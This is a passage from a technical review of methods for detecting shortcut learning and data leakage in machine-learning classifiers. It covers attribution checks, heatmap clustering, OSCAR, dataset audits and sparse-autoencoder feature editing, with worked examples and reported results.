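*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called AXE that uses only real rows. It takes the columns that an explanation ranks highest, finds the rows most similar on those columns to the row being explained, and tests whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that row. If the top-ranked columns are the ones that matter, the predictions should match. The team applied AXE to a diabetes prediction on which four attribution methods had disagreed. According to SHAP,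 the patient's body mass index lowered the predicted risk of diabetes, while according to Integrated Gradients it raised the risk. The AXE scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient.

They also recreated the attack in ten variations on credit and crime data, and compared explanations that named the protected column with ones that named the harmless decoy. AXE scored the true explanation higher every time, such as 1.00 to 0.68 in one credit test. Of two older measures, which alter columns and check how the output changes, one failed to do so in three of the ten cases and the other in seven. Like LIME and SHAP, these measures run the model on artificial rows, so a model built to fool LIME and SHAP can also fool them.

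However, AXE tests whether a column predicts the model's output, which a column can do even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose model A approves everyone with a positive score. An explanation that named only salary would score almost 100%. One that named only deposits, which the model ignores, would still score about 90%, because the two columns are on the same side of average for 90% of applicants. If deposits were an exact copy of salary, AXE could not tell the two explanations apart. The decoys in the attack test scored only 0.68 to 0.77, so they were fairly poor substitutes for the protected column, and the perfect record is little evidence of how AXE would do with closely correlated decoys.

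### Innocent columns that stand in for others

The correlated column that matters most may be missing from the table. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity but keeps a column for postcode district, and the model takes 30 points off the scores of applicants from district A. Half of all applicants live there, and 90% of them belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10% of applicants elsewhere. Postcode district is then a proxy for ethnicity, but a chart of feature attributions shows only "postcode".

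An auditor who knows the applicants' ethnicity can add it back as a column that the model ignores. For a minority applicant from district A, whose score is 15 points below average because of the postcode, marginal removal assigns all −15 to postcode and nothing to ethnicity. Conditional removal assigns −9 to postcode and −6 to ethnicity, because knowing the applicant's ethnicity makes district A much more likely. The −6 is useful here, even though the model ignores ethnicity, because it shows that scores differ between the groups.

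But conditional removal would also assign importance to ethnicity if the model used only income and incomes differed between ethnic groups. The method can't show whether the column responsible is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. The auditor also needed the ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants, which amounts to having bias labels.

Deleting a suspicious column and retraining doesn't settle whether a model relies on a shortcut either. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied 3.6 million records of network connections. In six of the seven attack categories, a single machine had sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, so its address was an obvious shortcut. Yet when they removed all the address columns and retrained a model made of decision trees, its score on new recordings fell only from 88.4 to 88.1.

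The original model may not have relied much on the addresses, or the new model may have found the same information elsewhere. Roy and Minu argue that port numbers and protocol fields tied the model to the test network, because the score rose to 92.6 when they removed those as well. The results varied by about 8 points between runs, so this rise is less certain than it looks. Adding timestamps raised the score to 99.3, because each kind of attack had been recorded in its own period. They found all this by inspecting the data and comparing models, without using attribution methods.

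### Why a sign can need causal knowledge

A suppressor's negative score can look like evidence against the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that correcting such mistakes requires knowing what causes what. In their first example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise. On average $C$ is 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

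With their figures, a glucose reading of 135 alone implies a 37% chance of diabetes. If $C$ was 100, the chance falls to 0.3%, because the breakfast explains the reading. If $C$ was 20, diabetes is almost certain. The conditional Shapley value of the large breakfast is therefore about −0.18, as though carbohydrates protected people from diabetes. In fact, breakfast is a suppressor. The glucose reading is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, so once its value is known, each cause becomes informative about the other.

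The same thing can happen to a column that is informative by itself. In a second invented example, a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative. The table also includes two measures of blood sugar, and a high BMI partly explains high readings on both. A developer who saw the negative values might try to repair a model that was using BMI correctly.

Their remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the other columns as if somebody had set them by hand. The contribution of feature $X_j$ in the context of the columns $S$ becomes

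$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means fixing those columns and cutting them off from their usual causes. A glucose value that somebody has set by hand says nothing about diabetes or breakfast, so the breakfast now scores zero. BMI gets a positive value. On real measurements of eight proteins, the new values also stayed closer than the ordinary ones to the simple association between each protein and the target.

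The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which is rarely available for a table of loan applicants, and computation grows quickly with the number of columns. It also explains the target $Y$, not the output of a particular model. It could help a developer understand why salary and deposits are related to repayment, but its result would be the same whichever model the lender used.

### Leaks that explanations found, and leaks without a column

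In at least one hospital project, attribution did expose a leak. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* (Shetty, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to sort 1,121 children into four respiratory diagnoses, using measurements and doctors' notes. The team first masked words that gave away the diagnosis, such as "wheeze" and "bronchitis". SHAP then gave unusually high scores to the respiratory examination notes. The team read those notes and found phrases such as "wheeze present", which the masking had apparently missed, so they dropped the column.

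SHAP highlighted the right column, and reading the notes showed what was wrong with it. Whether the column is a leak depends on how the tool will be used. A doctor hears a wheeze before making a diagnosis, so the note could be a proper input for a tool used after the examination, but it would be a leak in a tool meant to work without one.

The same project shows how a feature ranking could fail to reveal a leak. Shetty and colleagues write that they filled in missing measurements with ordinary averages, but their printed formula uses the average among patients with the same diagnosis. If they followed the formula, every column with gaps would contain information about the diagnosis, and SHAP would have ranked columns such as respiratory rate and serum bicarbonate highly. Both were in fact among the top features that the team considered clinically sensible. Plausible feature names are therefore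 weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from billing codes alone, and reached AUCs of about 0.97. Codes for palliative care and "do not resuscitate" came near the top of the feature rankings, which confirmed the leak they already suspected. But in one model, a superficial injury to the cornea came 17th. They suggest, but did not test, that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable. If so, the ranking revealed a shortcut that nobody would have thought to check for.

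In network security, *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) explained its models by approximating them with small decision trees that a person can read. The trees showed that the models relied on "time to live", a counter that drops each time a data packet passes through a router and so partly reflects where the sender is. After the researchers collected new data to remove this artifact, the next trees showed a second one, in the field for a connection's initial window size. After another round of collection, they saw no other obvious shortcuts. Results from LIME and SHAP were consistent with the first finding, but the researchers considered them insufficient to establish it.

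In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found similar suspected shortcuts in encrypted traffic without explaining a model. They ranked packet fields by their statistical association with the label, used their knowledge of network protocols to choose the suspicious ones, and only then tested classifiers with those fields masked. On one ransomware dataset, masking addresses and ports lowered a neural network's accuracy from 39% to 29%.

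Some leaks don't come from any particular column, so ranking columns won't reveal them. If the same row appears in both the training and test sets, for example, a model can do well by remembering it. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets and found that duplicated rows inflated the scores of random forests (models that average many decision trees) more than those of the other models it tested.

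The water-quality data had a related problem. The sensors recorded every second or two, so a random split put almost identical readings in the training and test sets. Testing on data from a later period exposed this, with a random forest's score falling from 0.976 to 0.341. Neji and colleagues say that SHAP exposed leakage in the first release, because nearly all the importance fell on columns that defined the label or on copies of them. But the model had no other inputs, so any explanation method would have given that result.

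### Understanding the chart and trusting the model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* is the largest user study of tabular explanations covered so far. It used a loan model with five inputs: age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. In test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each of the 818 participants took one of eleven surveys, which all showed the same seven loan decisions. One decision involved a man and a woman who differed only in the sex column but received different answers.

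Six of the surveys compared existing charts, including two SHAP charts and one from LIME. The researchers gave every chart the same importance values where possible, so the comparison concerns the displays and not the accuracy of the methods. They measured comprehension by asking whether the model would approve the loan, which column mattered most and which columns pushed towards approval or rejection. LIME's chart scored highest, at 41.2, and a display of if-then rules scored lowest, at 23.0.

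Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), and perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

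Three experiments then tested whether these links were causal. Adding explicit numbers to a chart that lacked them raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. Replacing the model with a fairer one lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44. Making the display more complicated without changing the model lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20.

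Self-interest influenced trust more than any of the designs did. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they thought it would approve them or agreed that it should refuse them.

These results are little help in judging whether people can detect unknown shortcuts, because participants knew what kind of problem to look for. Comparing the matched man and woman was also close to an intervention test, and participants could read the result themselves. Some raised a false alarm about the fairer model, calling it discriminatory because sex and age were named among its inputs. If the model had used a postcode or an employer code to the same effect, they might have found the names reassuring.

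There is less evidence from tables than from images on whether explanations reveal shortcuts the reader does not suspect. There seems to be no tabular counterpart to the blinded study of dog-breed classifiers. The hospital notes, the network counter and the horse tag are all published successes, so they do not show how often an explanation fails to raise suspicion. A lender could measure this with little effort by planting a shortcut in a column with an unremarkable name, such as a branch code, and training one model that relies on it and one that does not. Loan officers who did not know about the planted shortcut would then judge both models from their SHAP charts.

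## Searching a whole dataset for candidate shortcuts

A bright corner that is easy to dismiss as noise in one heatmap is more noticeable when it recurs across a dataset. If 2% of 5,000 X-rays have a hospital tag and the classifier relies on it, the heatmaps for those 100 or so images should resemble one another. Several methods use a computer to search the whole dataset for such patterns and give a person a short list of candidates to check. Some can work without anyone suspecting the tag first, though others need labels that a developer may not have.

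### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to separate out the tagged horse pictures. They computed an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrank the heatmaps to the same small size and grouped the similar ones. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

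if one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ is the table of similarities and $D$ contains its row totals. If the heatmaps form four groups with no similarity between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If there is a little similarity between the groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A large jump of this kind, known as an eigengap, indicates well-separated groups.

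The reviewer then inspects a handful of groups instead of thousands of images. For example, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans reduced to 2 mm resolution and gives the reviewer an average heatmap for each group.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one group the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other features of riding events. In the other two they highlighted the copyright tag, with portrait-format pictures in one group and landscape-format pictures in the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produces this summary without any human interaction, but a person still had to look at the groups to recognise the hurdles and the tag.

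A more impressive result came from the deep network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers because it hardly used the tag. Its eigengaps for the class "aeroplane" were large, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain blue sky. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

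### What stands out and what clustering misses

A shortcut stands out in SpRAy if the model uses it for some images of a class but not others, and it always appears in about the same place. Position matters because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose each heatmap has one bright cell with value 1 and zeros elsewhere. Two heatmaps with the same bright cell are at distance 0. If the tag moves from the left corner to the right, the distance becomes $\sqrt{2}$, which is also the distance between a heatmap of a tag and a heatmap of a horse. This is probably why the tagged horses formed two groups, since resizing moves and stretches a tag differently in portrait and landscape pictures.

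A search for unusual groups could miss a cue that the model uses for every image in a class, because those images form a single group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The average heatmap for boats shows this shortcut, with relevance concentrated along the bottom. A reviewer should therefore look at the largest group as well as the unusual ones.

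A cue can also be too rare to form a group. The results also depend on the number of groups, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. For example, 100 tagged X-rays might be absorbed into a larger group if there are too few groups, or be split across several if there are too many. The paper also ranks classes by their eigengaps to help a reviewer decide where to look first, though a class like "boat" might rank low.

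Delzer and Bender illustrate SpRAy with an easy case, in which half of the handwritten zeros were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy cleanly separated the zeros the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape, but it did poorly in their harder experiments. Overlapping cues, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are difficult to separate because heatmaps highlight the same pixels for each. Delzer and Bender suggest grouping relevance scores from a deeper layer of the network, where different channels tend to respond to different concepts. But people cannot read those scores as a picture, so they have to look through the images in each group to work out what they have in common.

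A clear group of tagged images does not prove that the network relies on the tag either. Explanation methods can assign high importance to conspicuous marks even when a network has no reason to use them, so the tagged images might form a group for such a network too. SpRAy needs no bias labels or second model, but the developer still has to remove the tag and see whether the predictions change.

### OSCAR and its three networks

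Grouping heatmaps is less useful when the reviewer cannot recognise the cue, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OSCAR, which compares heatmaps from three networks instead. In one task, the audited network predicts pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from chest X-rays. A second network predicts the same condition but is trained on data balanced by sex, and a third predicts the patient's sex. If the audited network relies on signs of sex, its heatmaps should resemble the sex network's in ways that the balanced network's do not.

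OSCAR divides every heatmap into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid, and averages the scores in each. It ranks the regions within each image, then takes each region's median rank over the test set, which gives one list of ranks per network. The ranks do not depend on a heatmap's overall scale, so a network cannot stand out just because its gradients are larger everywhere, as may have happened with the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained.

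Next, OSCAR computes the correlation between the lists of the audited network ($A$) and the sex network ($S$) after removing what the balanced network ($B$) explains. In terms of the ordinary correlations, this partial correlation is

$$\rho_{AS\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AS} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the audited and sex networks have a correlation of 0.64, partly because any network relies on the chest more than the empty border. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with the balanced network, the partial correlation is zero, and there is no sign of a shortcut. If the correlations with the balanced network are 0.3 instead, the partial correlation is 0.60.

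To create shortcuts, Achara and colleagues made the training data very uneven. Of the 5,000 X-rays with effusion, 4,975 came from women, and of the 5,000 without it, 4,975 came from men. The partial correlations for the X-rays were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the attribute was gender, they were between 0.85 and 0.97. On brain scans, where the task was to recognise Alzheimer's disease and the attribute was sex, the partial correlation was 0.89.

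Weakening the shortcut gives better evidence. As the team raised the number of exceptions in each minority group from 25 to 2,000, the partial correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the photographs. The ordinary correlation between the audited and sex networks hardly changed on the X-rays, so the balanced network is an important part of the method. The team suggests that the partial correlation typically falls below zero when the cue is confined to certain places, such as parts of the face, and to around zero when it is spread across the image. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only two sets of images.

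Their significance tests deserve some caution because they shuffle the regions as if each were independent of its neighbours. The team made most of its heatmaps with Grad-CAM from the last block of the network. For ResNet50, one of their networks, such a heatmap has only 49 values before it is enlarged to fit the picture. Neighbouring regions are therefore often nearly identical, which tends to make p-values too small.

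OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the partial correlation. On the photographs, it highlighted the lower face when the shortcut was strong and more of the hair when it was weak. To test the maps, the team weakened the network's features in the shortcut regions and strengthened them in the task-related regions. Worst-group accuracy on the photographs rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for ResNet50, whereas maps with shuffled locations left it at about 21% on average, so the gain depended on location. On the X-rays, where the cue was diffuse, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for a second network it fell slightly.

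The team lists "no shortcut annotations" among its requirements for an audit, meaning that nobody has to outline the cue or collect examples of it. OSCAR still needs sex or gender labels for the training images, a decision to test that attribute, and enough images from each group to train a balanced network (8,874 photographs and 10,000 X-rays in these experiments). A developer with those labels can compute worst-group accuracy directly, as the team did to confirm that the shortcuts existed. OSCAR adds information about where the shortcut is. It would not find a hospital tag in a dataset that records only sex, unless the tag correlated with sex.

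### Several shortcuts in different places

OSCAR takes a median over all the images, so it can miss a cue that matters in only some of them. If a network relies on the left corner in 30% of X-rays and ignores it in the rest, the other 70% mostly determine that region's median rank. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that keeps the images separate for longer.

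The method compares the same three kinds of network on each image and makes two maps. The shortcut map shows where the audited network agrees with the attribute network beyond what the balanced network explains. The task map shows where it agrees with the balanced network beyond what the attribute network explains. The method then groups images with similar pairs of maps, using either K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns. Most of the experiments used NMF with eight patterns.

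The team tested two kinds of network on five datasets: the celebrity photographs, the chest X-rays, Waterbirds, tissue slides from different medical centres, and skin lesions from two collections. On the X-rays, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and the task patterns on the lungs. On Waterbirds, the task patterns were in the centre, where the birds usually are, and the shortcut patterns were more spread out. In one group of celebrity photographs, the audited network was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond hair, and blond men were rare in the training data.

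That error rate is unusually high because the team chose to display the two groups with the highest error rates in each dataset. A fairer test used half of each test set to estimate how often the network failed in each group, and then ranked the images in the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of these new images contained well over 20% of the errors. The ranking helps decide which images to look at, but it requires correct labels for half of the test set. The test sets were also balanced, so they contained plenty of images on which the shortcut fails. A developer whose test data has the same bias as the training data would see far fewer of the errors that the risk scores depend on.

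Achara and colleagues tested whether the maps had found what the networks used by covering an eighth of each image, chosen using the average maps of its group. On Waterbirds, covering the task regions lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions outside the main shortcut areas, so the task maps had found regions that mattered to the network's accuracy. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points but did not narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. Covering shortcut regions narrowed that gap in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network.

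Adjusting features inside the networks worked better. When the team weakened shortcut regions and strengthened task regions, the gap shrank in all ten combinations, though by only 0.1 points in one. Five rounds of adjustment on the transformer networks reduced it by 6.5 to 20.3 points. These interventions combine two changes, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the shortcut map alone was right. On the tissue slides and skin lesions, weakening only the shortcut regions did not reliably help. The team attributes this to cues such as staining, colour and resolution, which have no particular location.

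The shortcut maps are also easy to misread. A region's score is the product of two numbers, which measure how much more or less important the region is to the audited and attribute networks than the balanced network would suggest. The score is 4 whether both numbers are 2 or both are −2, so a bright region can be one that both networks emphasise or one that both neglect. The same is true of OSCAR's maps. The team acknowledges this and warns against treating the regions as proven causes.

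The new method needs the same attribute labels and balanced network as OSCAR, and it tests one attribute at a time. For several unknown shortcuts, the team suggests first proposing attributes with a slice discovery method, which looks for groups of images on which a model performs badly. The new method may find shortcuts in unexpected places, but only for attributes that someone has already named.

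### Predictions that look unusual for the model

Counterfactual modality attribution needs no attribute labels because it looks for individual predictions that differ from the model's usual behaviour. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Which Modality Decides?* for classifiers that take both an image and a text as input, such as an X-ray and a report. Two generative models propose small edits to the image and the text until the classifier's answer changes. The method then restores the original image, the original text or both, and measures how the score for the original answer recovers.

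Let $v(\varnothing)$ be the score with both edits in place, $v(I)$ the score with the original image restored, $v(T)$ the score with the original text restored, and $v(IT)$ the score with both. The contributions of the image, the text and their interaction are

$$\Phi_I = v(I)-v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T)-v(\varnothing),$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(IT)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing).$$

Suppose the four scores are −2, 3, −1.5 and 4. The image contributes 5, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0.5, so this prediction depends mainly on the image. Relying on the image could be appropriate. The method flags the prediction only if these contributions are far from those of most other inputs, as measured by the distance to the 25th nearest example in a reference population.

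Hasić and colleagues planted a small mark in the corner of 2% of a set of handwritten digits, always with the label 0. In another version, a line in the accompanying text gave away the label in 2% of cases. On chest X-rays, a hospital marker indicated an abnormal image in 6% of 2,182 studies. They tested the method on inputs where the classifier followed the planted cue against the other evidence, and on inputs without a cue. A higher threshold flags more predictions:

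| Threshold | Digits: image cue caught | Digits: text cue caught | X-rays: image cue caught | False alarms: digits | False alarms: X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.1% | 61.9% | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 81.0% | 100% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

At a threshold of 0.10, the method caught every image cue and 73.8% of the text cues without a false alarm. These results are good, but the tests were very small. Each group started with 15 digits or 10 X-rays, and the team removed some from the shortcut groups because they did not follow the cue. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18% given no false alarms on 15 inputs, or 26% given none on 10 (the upper ends of one-sided 95% confidence intervals).

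The test also suited rare shortcuts. The reference populations contained 200 digits or 100 X-rays, with four examples of each shortcut. A prediction based on the corner mark could have at most four close neighbours that shared the mark, so its 25th nearest neighbour had to be an ordinary input. If 40 of the 200 digits had the mark, the 25th neighbour could also be a marked digit, and the prediction would look typical. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss common shortcuts. SpRAy can miss rare ones because it needs enough similar heatmaps to form a group.

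To stand out, a shortcut must also change the balance of attribution between image and text. The change was obvious here because the text received 71.7% of the attribution for X-rays without the marker, while the image received 77.7% for X-rays with it. If a classifier always relied mainly on the image, a switch from the lungs to the marker might go unnoticed.

The flagged predictions come with edits that a person can inspect. In one case, removing the corner mark changed the answer from 0 to 7, the digit in the picture. The edited regions overlapped closely with the planted image cues (0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match). An existing method, InterSHAP, separated shortcut predictions from normal ones about equally well but could not locate the cue. Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, or five to eight days for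 10,000 inputs. The method also needs generative models suited to the images and texts.

### Auditing the data instead of the model

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, search for shortcuts before anyone has trained the model. Their method, G-AUDIT, takes the attributes recorded with a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, and gives each one two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$. It is based on mutual information,

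$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y\mid A)$ is what remains once the attribute is known. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, where tag and diagnosis agreed in 95% of cases, the mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

Detectability measures how well a model could recover the attribute from the input. This matters because a classifier cannot use the hospital as a shortcut if the X-ray contains no trace of it. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute and compares its predictions with the recorded values. If the disease affects the image, this model might predict the hospital from signs of pneumonia, so G-AUDIT trains one model on the sick patients and another on the healthy ones. An attribute with high scores for both utility and detectability is a candidate shortcut.

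These are the scores for a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with a label for malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The original height was still detectable after the team resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions. A heatmap could hardly reveal this, because the original height doesn't correspond to a particular place in the image. A reviewer might see scattered bright spots and have no reason to connect them with a clinic.

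The utilities look tiny, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much they could affect a classifier's performance. They added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images, varied how strongly it correlated with the label, and tested classifiers on images where the correlation was reversed. At utilities like those of the leading attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since few hospitals would encounter a complete reversal.

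In health records, where the task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for two of the three kinds of language. This does not rule out unequal treatment, because one specialty had only female patients and in another about 95% were Black. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, where the task was to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature is easy to detect in a table that marks it with a special value, and it may reflect the hospital's routine more than the patient's illness.

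G-AUDIT cannot show whether a particular model uses the candidate shortcuts it finds. The experiments with OSCAR illustrate why this matters, because the patient's sex was almost equally detectable in the internal features of two X-ray networks, but only the biased one had a serious shortcut. A simple classifier could predict sex from these features with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one, which had much better worst-group accuracy.

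For the horse benchmark, G-AUDIT would give the copyright tag the same scores whichever classifier a developer meant to use, whereas heatmaps and edited pictures revealed a difference between the two classifiers. G-AUDIT would also need somebody to have recorded the tag, and nobody had. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically detect watermarks and chest drains like those researchers had found by hand, but it can do so only if the dataset has a column for them. UNMASK avoids this problem for some text patterns by generating its own attributes as small programs. For pictures, a group of similar heatmaps can suggest what the missing column should be. A developer who finds the horse tag with SpRAy can then label a sample of images for it, measure how strongly it is associated with horses, and paste it onto other pictures to see whether the classifier responds.

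## Inspecting a model's internal features

Someone has to notice a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, before it can be labelled in a dataset. A heatmap can highlight the corner of the X-ray, but the reader still has to work out what the network responded to there. With TCAV, the user has to name the concept first. Another approach is to list what the network's internal units respond to and ask a person to judge each item. If a profession classifier has a unit that responds to words referring to women, and that unit affects its answers, anyone who understands the task can see the problem, even if they had never thought of gender.

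Individual neurons make poor entries in a list of a model's features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and several neurons may respond to the same thing. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an additional network that looks for such directions without using labels. It takes the activity of one layer, a list of numbers $x$, and rewrites it as

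$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant and each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature. (An SAE feature is part of the network's internal activity, unlike a pixel or a column.) The number $f_i(x)$ is never negative and measures how active the feature is on the current input. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction on the right-hand side, training minimises

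$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few features from a very long list. For the word "she" in a nurse's biography, the description might assign 3 to "female pronoun", 2 to "hospital work" and 0 to nearly every other feature.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers produce 512 numbers for each token. To find out what a feature stands for, a person looks at the passages that activate it most and the words whose probability it changes most. Crowdworkers rated these features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

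### SHIFT and the biographies

Marks and colleagues then used the features to repair a classifier with a method they call SHIFT. The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

The first step is to find the features that affect the classifier. If $m(x)$ is the classifier's loss on a biography $x$, the effect of a feature is

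$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x),$$

the change in loss when somebody switches the feature off. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects by averaging gradients as a feature's activity falls to zero, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. The baseline is less arbitrary here than a black image, because zero means that the feature is absent. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

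Next, they examined all 67 features and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data to recover any accuracy it might have lost.

They tested the results on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. An agreement with gender of 50% is what chance would give:

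| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
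| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. After SHIFT and further training, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues also tried applying SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Switching off neurons worked much less well even when they used gender labels to choose which ones.

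The concept bottleneck is a simpler alternative that classifies a biography using only its similarity to a set of concepts. It achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement in accuracy without an SAE.

These are some of the best results for any method without bias labels, but the people who judged the features had designed the task and knew that the shortcut was gender. Judges who didn't know this might have classified some of the 67 features differently. Gender is also an easy shortcut to recognise, and someone who read a few dozen of the training biographies would probably have noticed that every nurse was a woman. A stricter test would have blinded judges assess feature lists from both a biased and an unbiased classifier.

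### Automated versions

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after somebody switches the chosen features off, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task, the score is

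$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the edit achieved all the possible improvement. SHIFT scores 0.86 before further training, based on the figures in the table.

In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human reader. It receives the five passages that most activate a feature and the five words that the feature most promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each of several named concepts. The procedure switches off influential features that Claude rates as unrelated to the profession. After some tuning, Claude's agreement with human ratings was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude tended to give related features a zero, and such errors would lead the procedure to switch off features that the classifier legitimately needs.

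The other version trains a second classifier to predict gender and switches off the features that contribute most to that classifier, without anyone inspecting them. This takes seconds and is useful for ranking SAEs, but it requires gender labels. It tests whether an SAE separates gender from profession, but not whether anyone could have discovered that gender was the problem.

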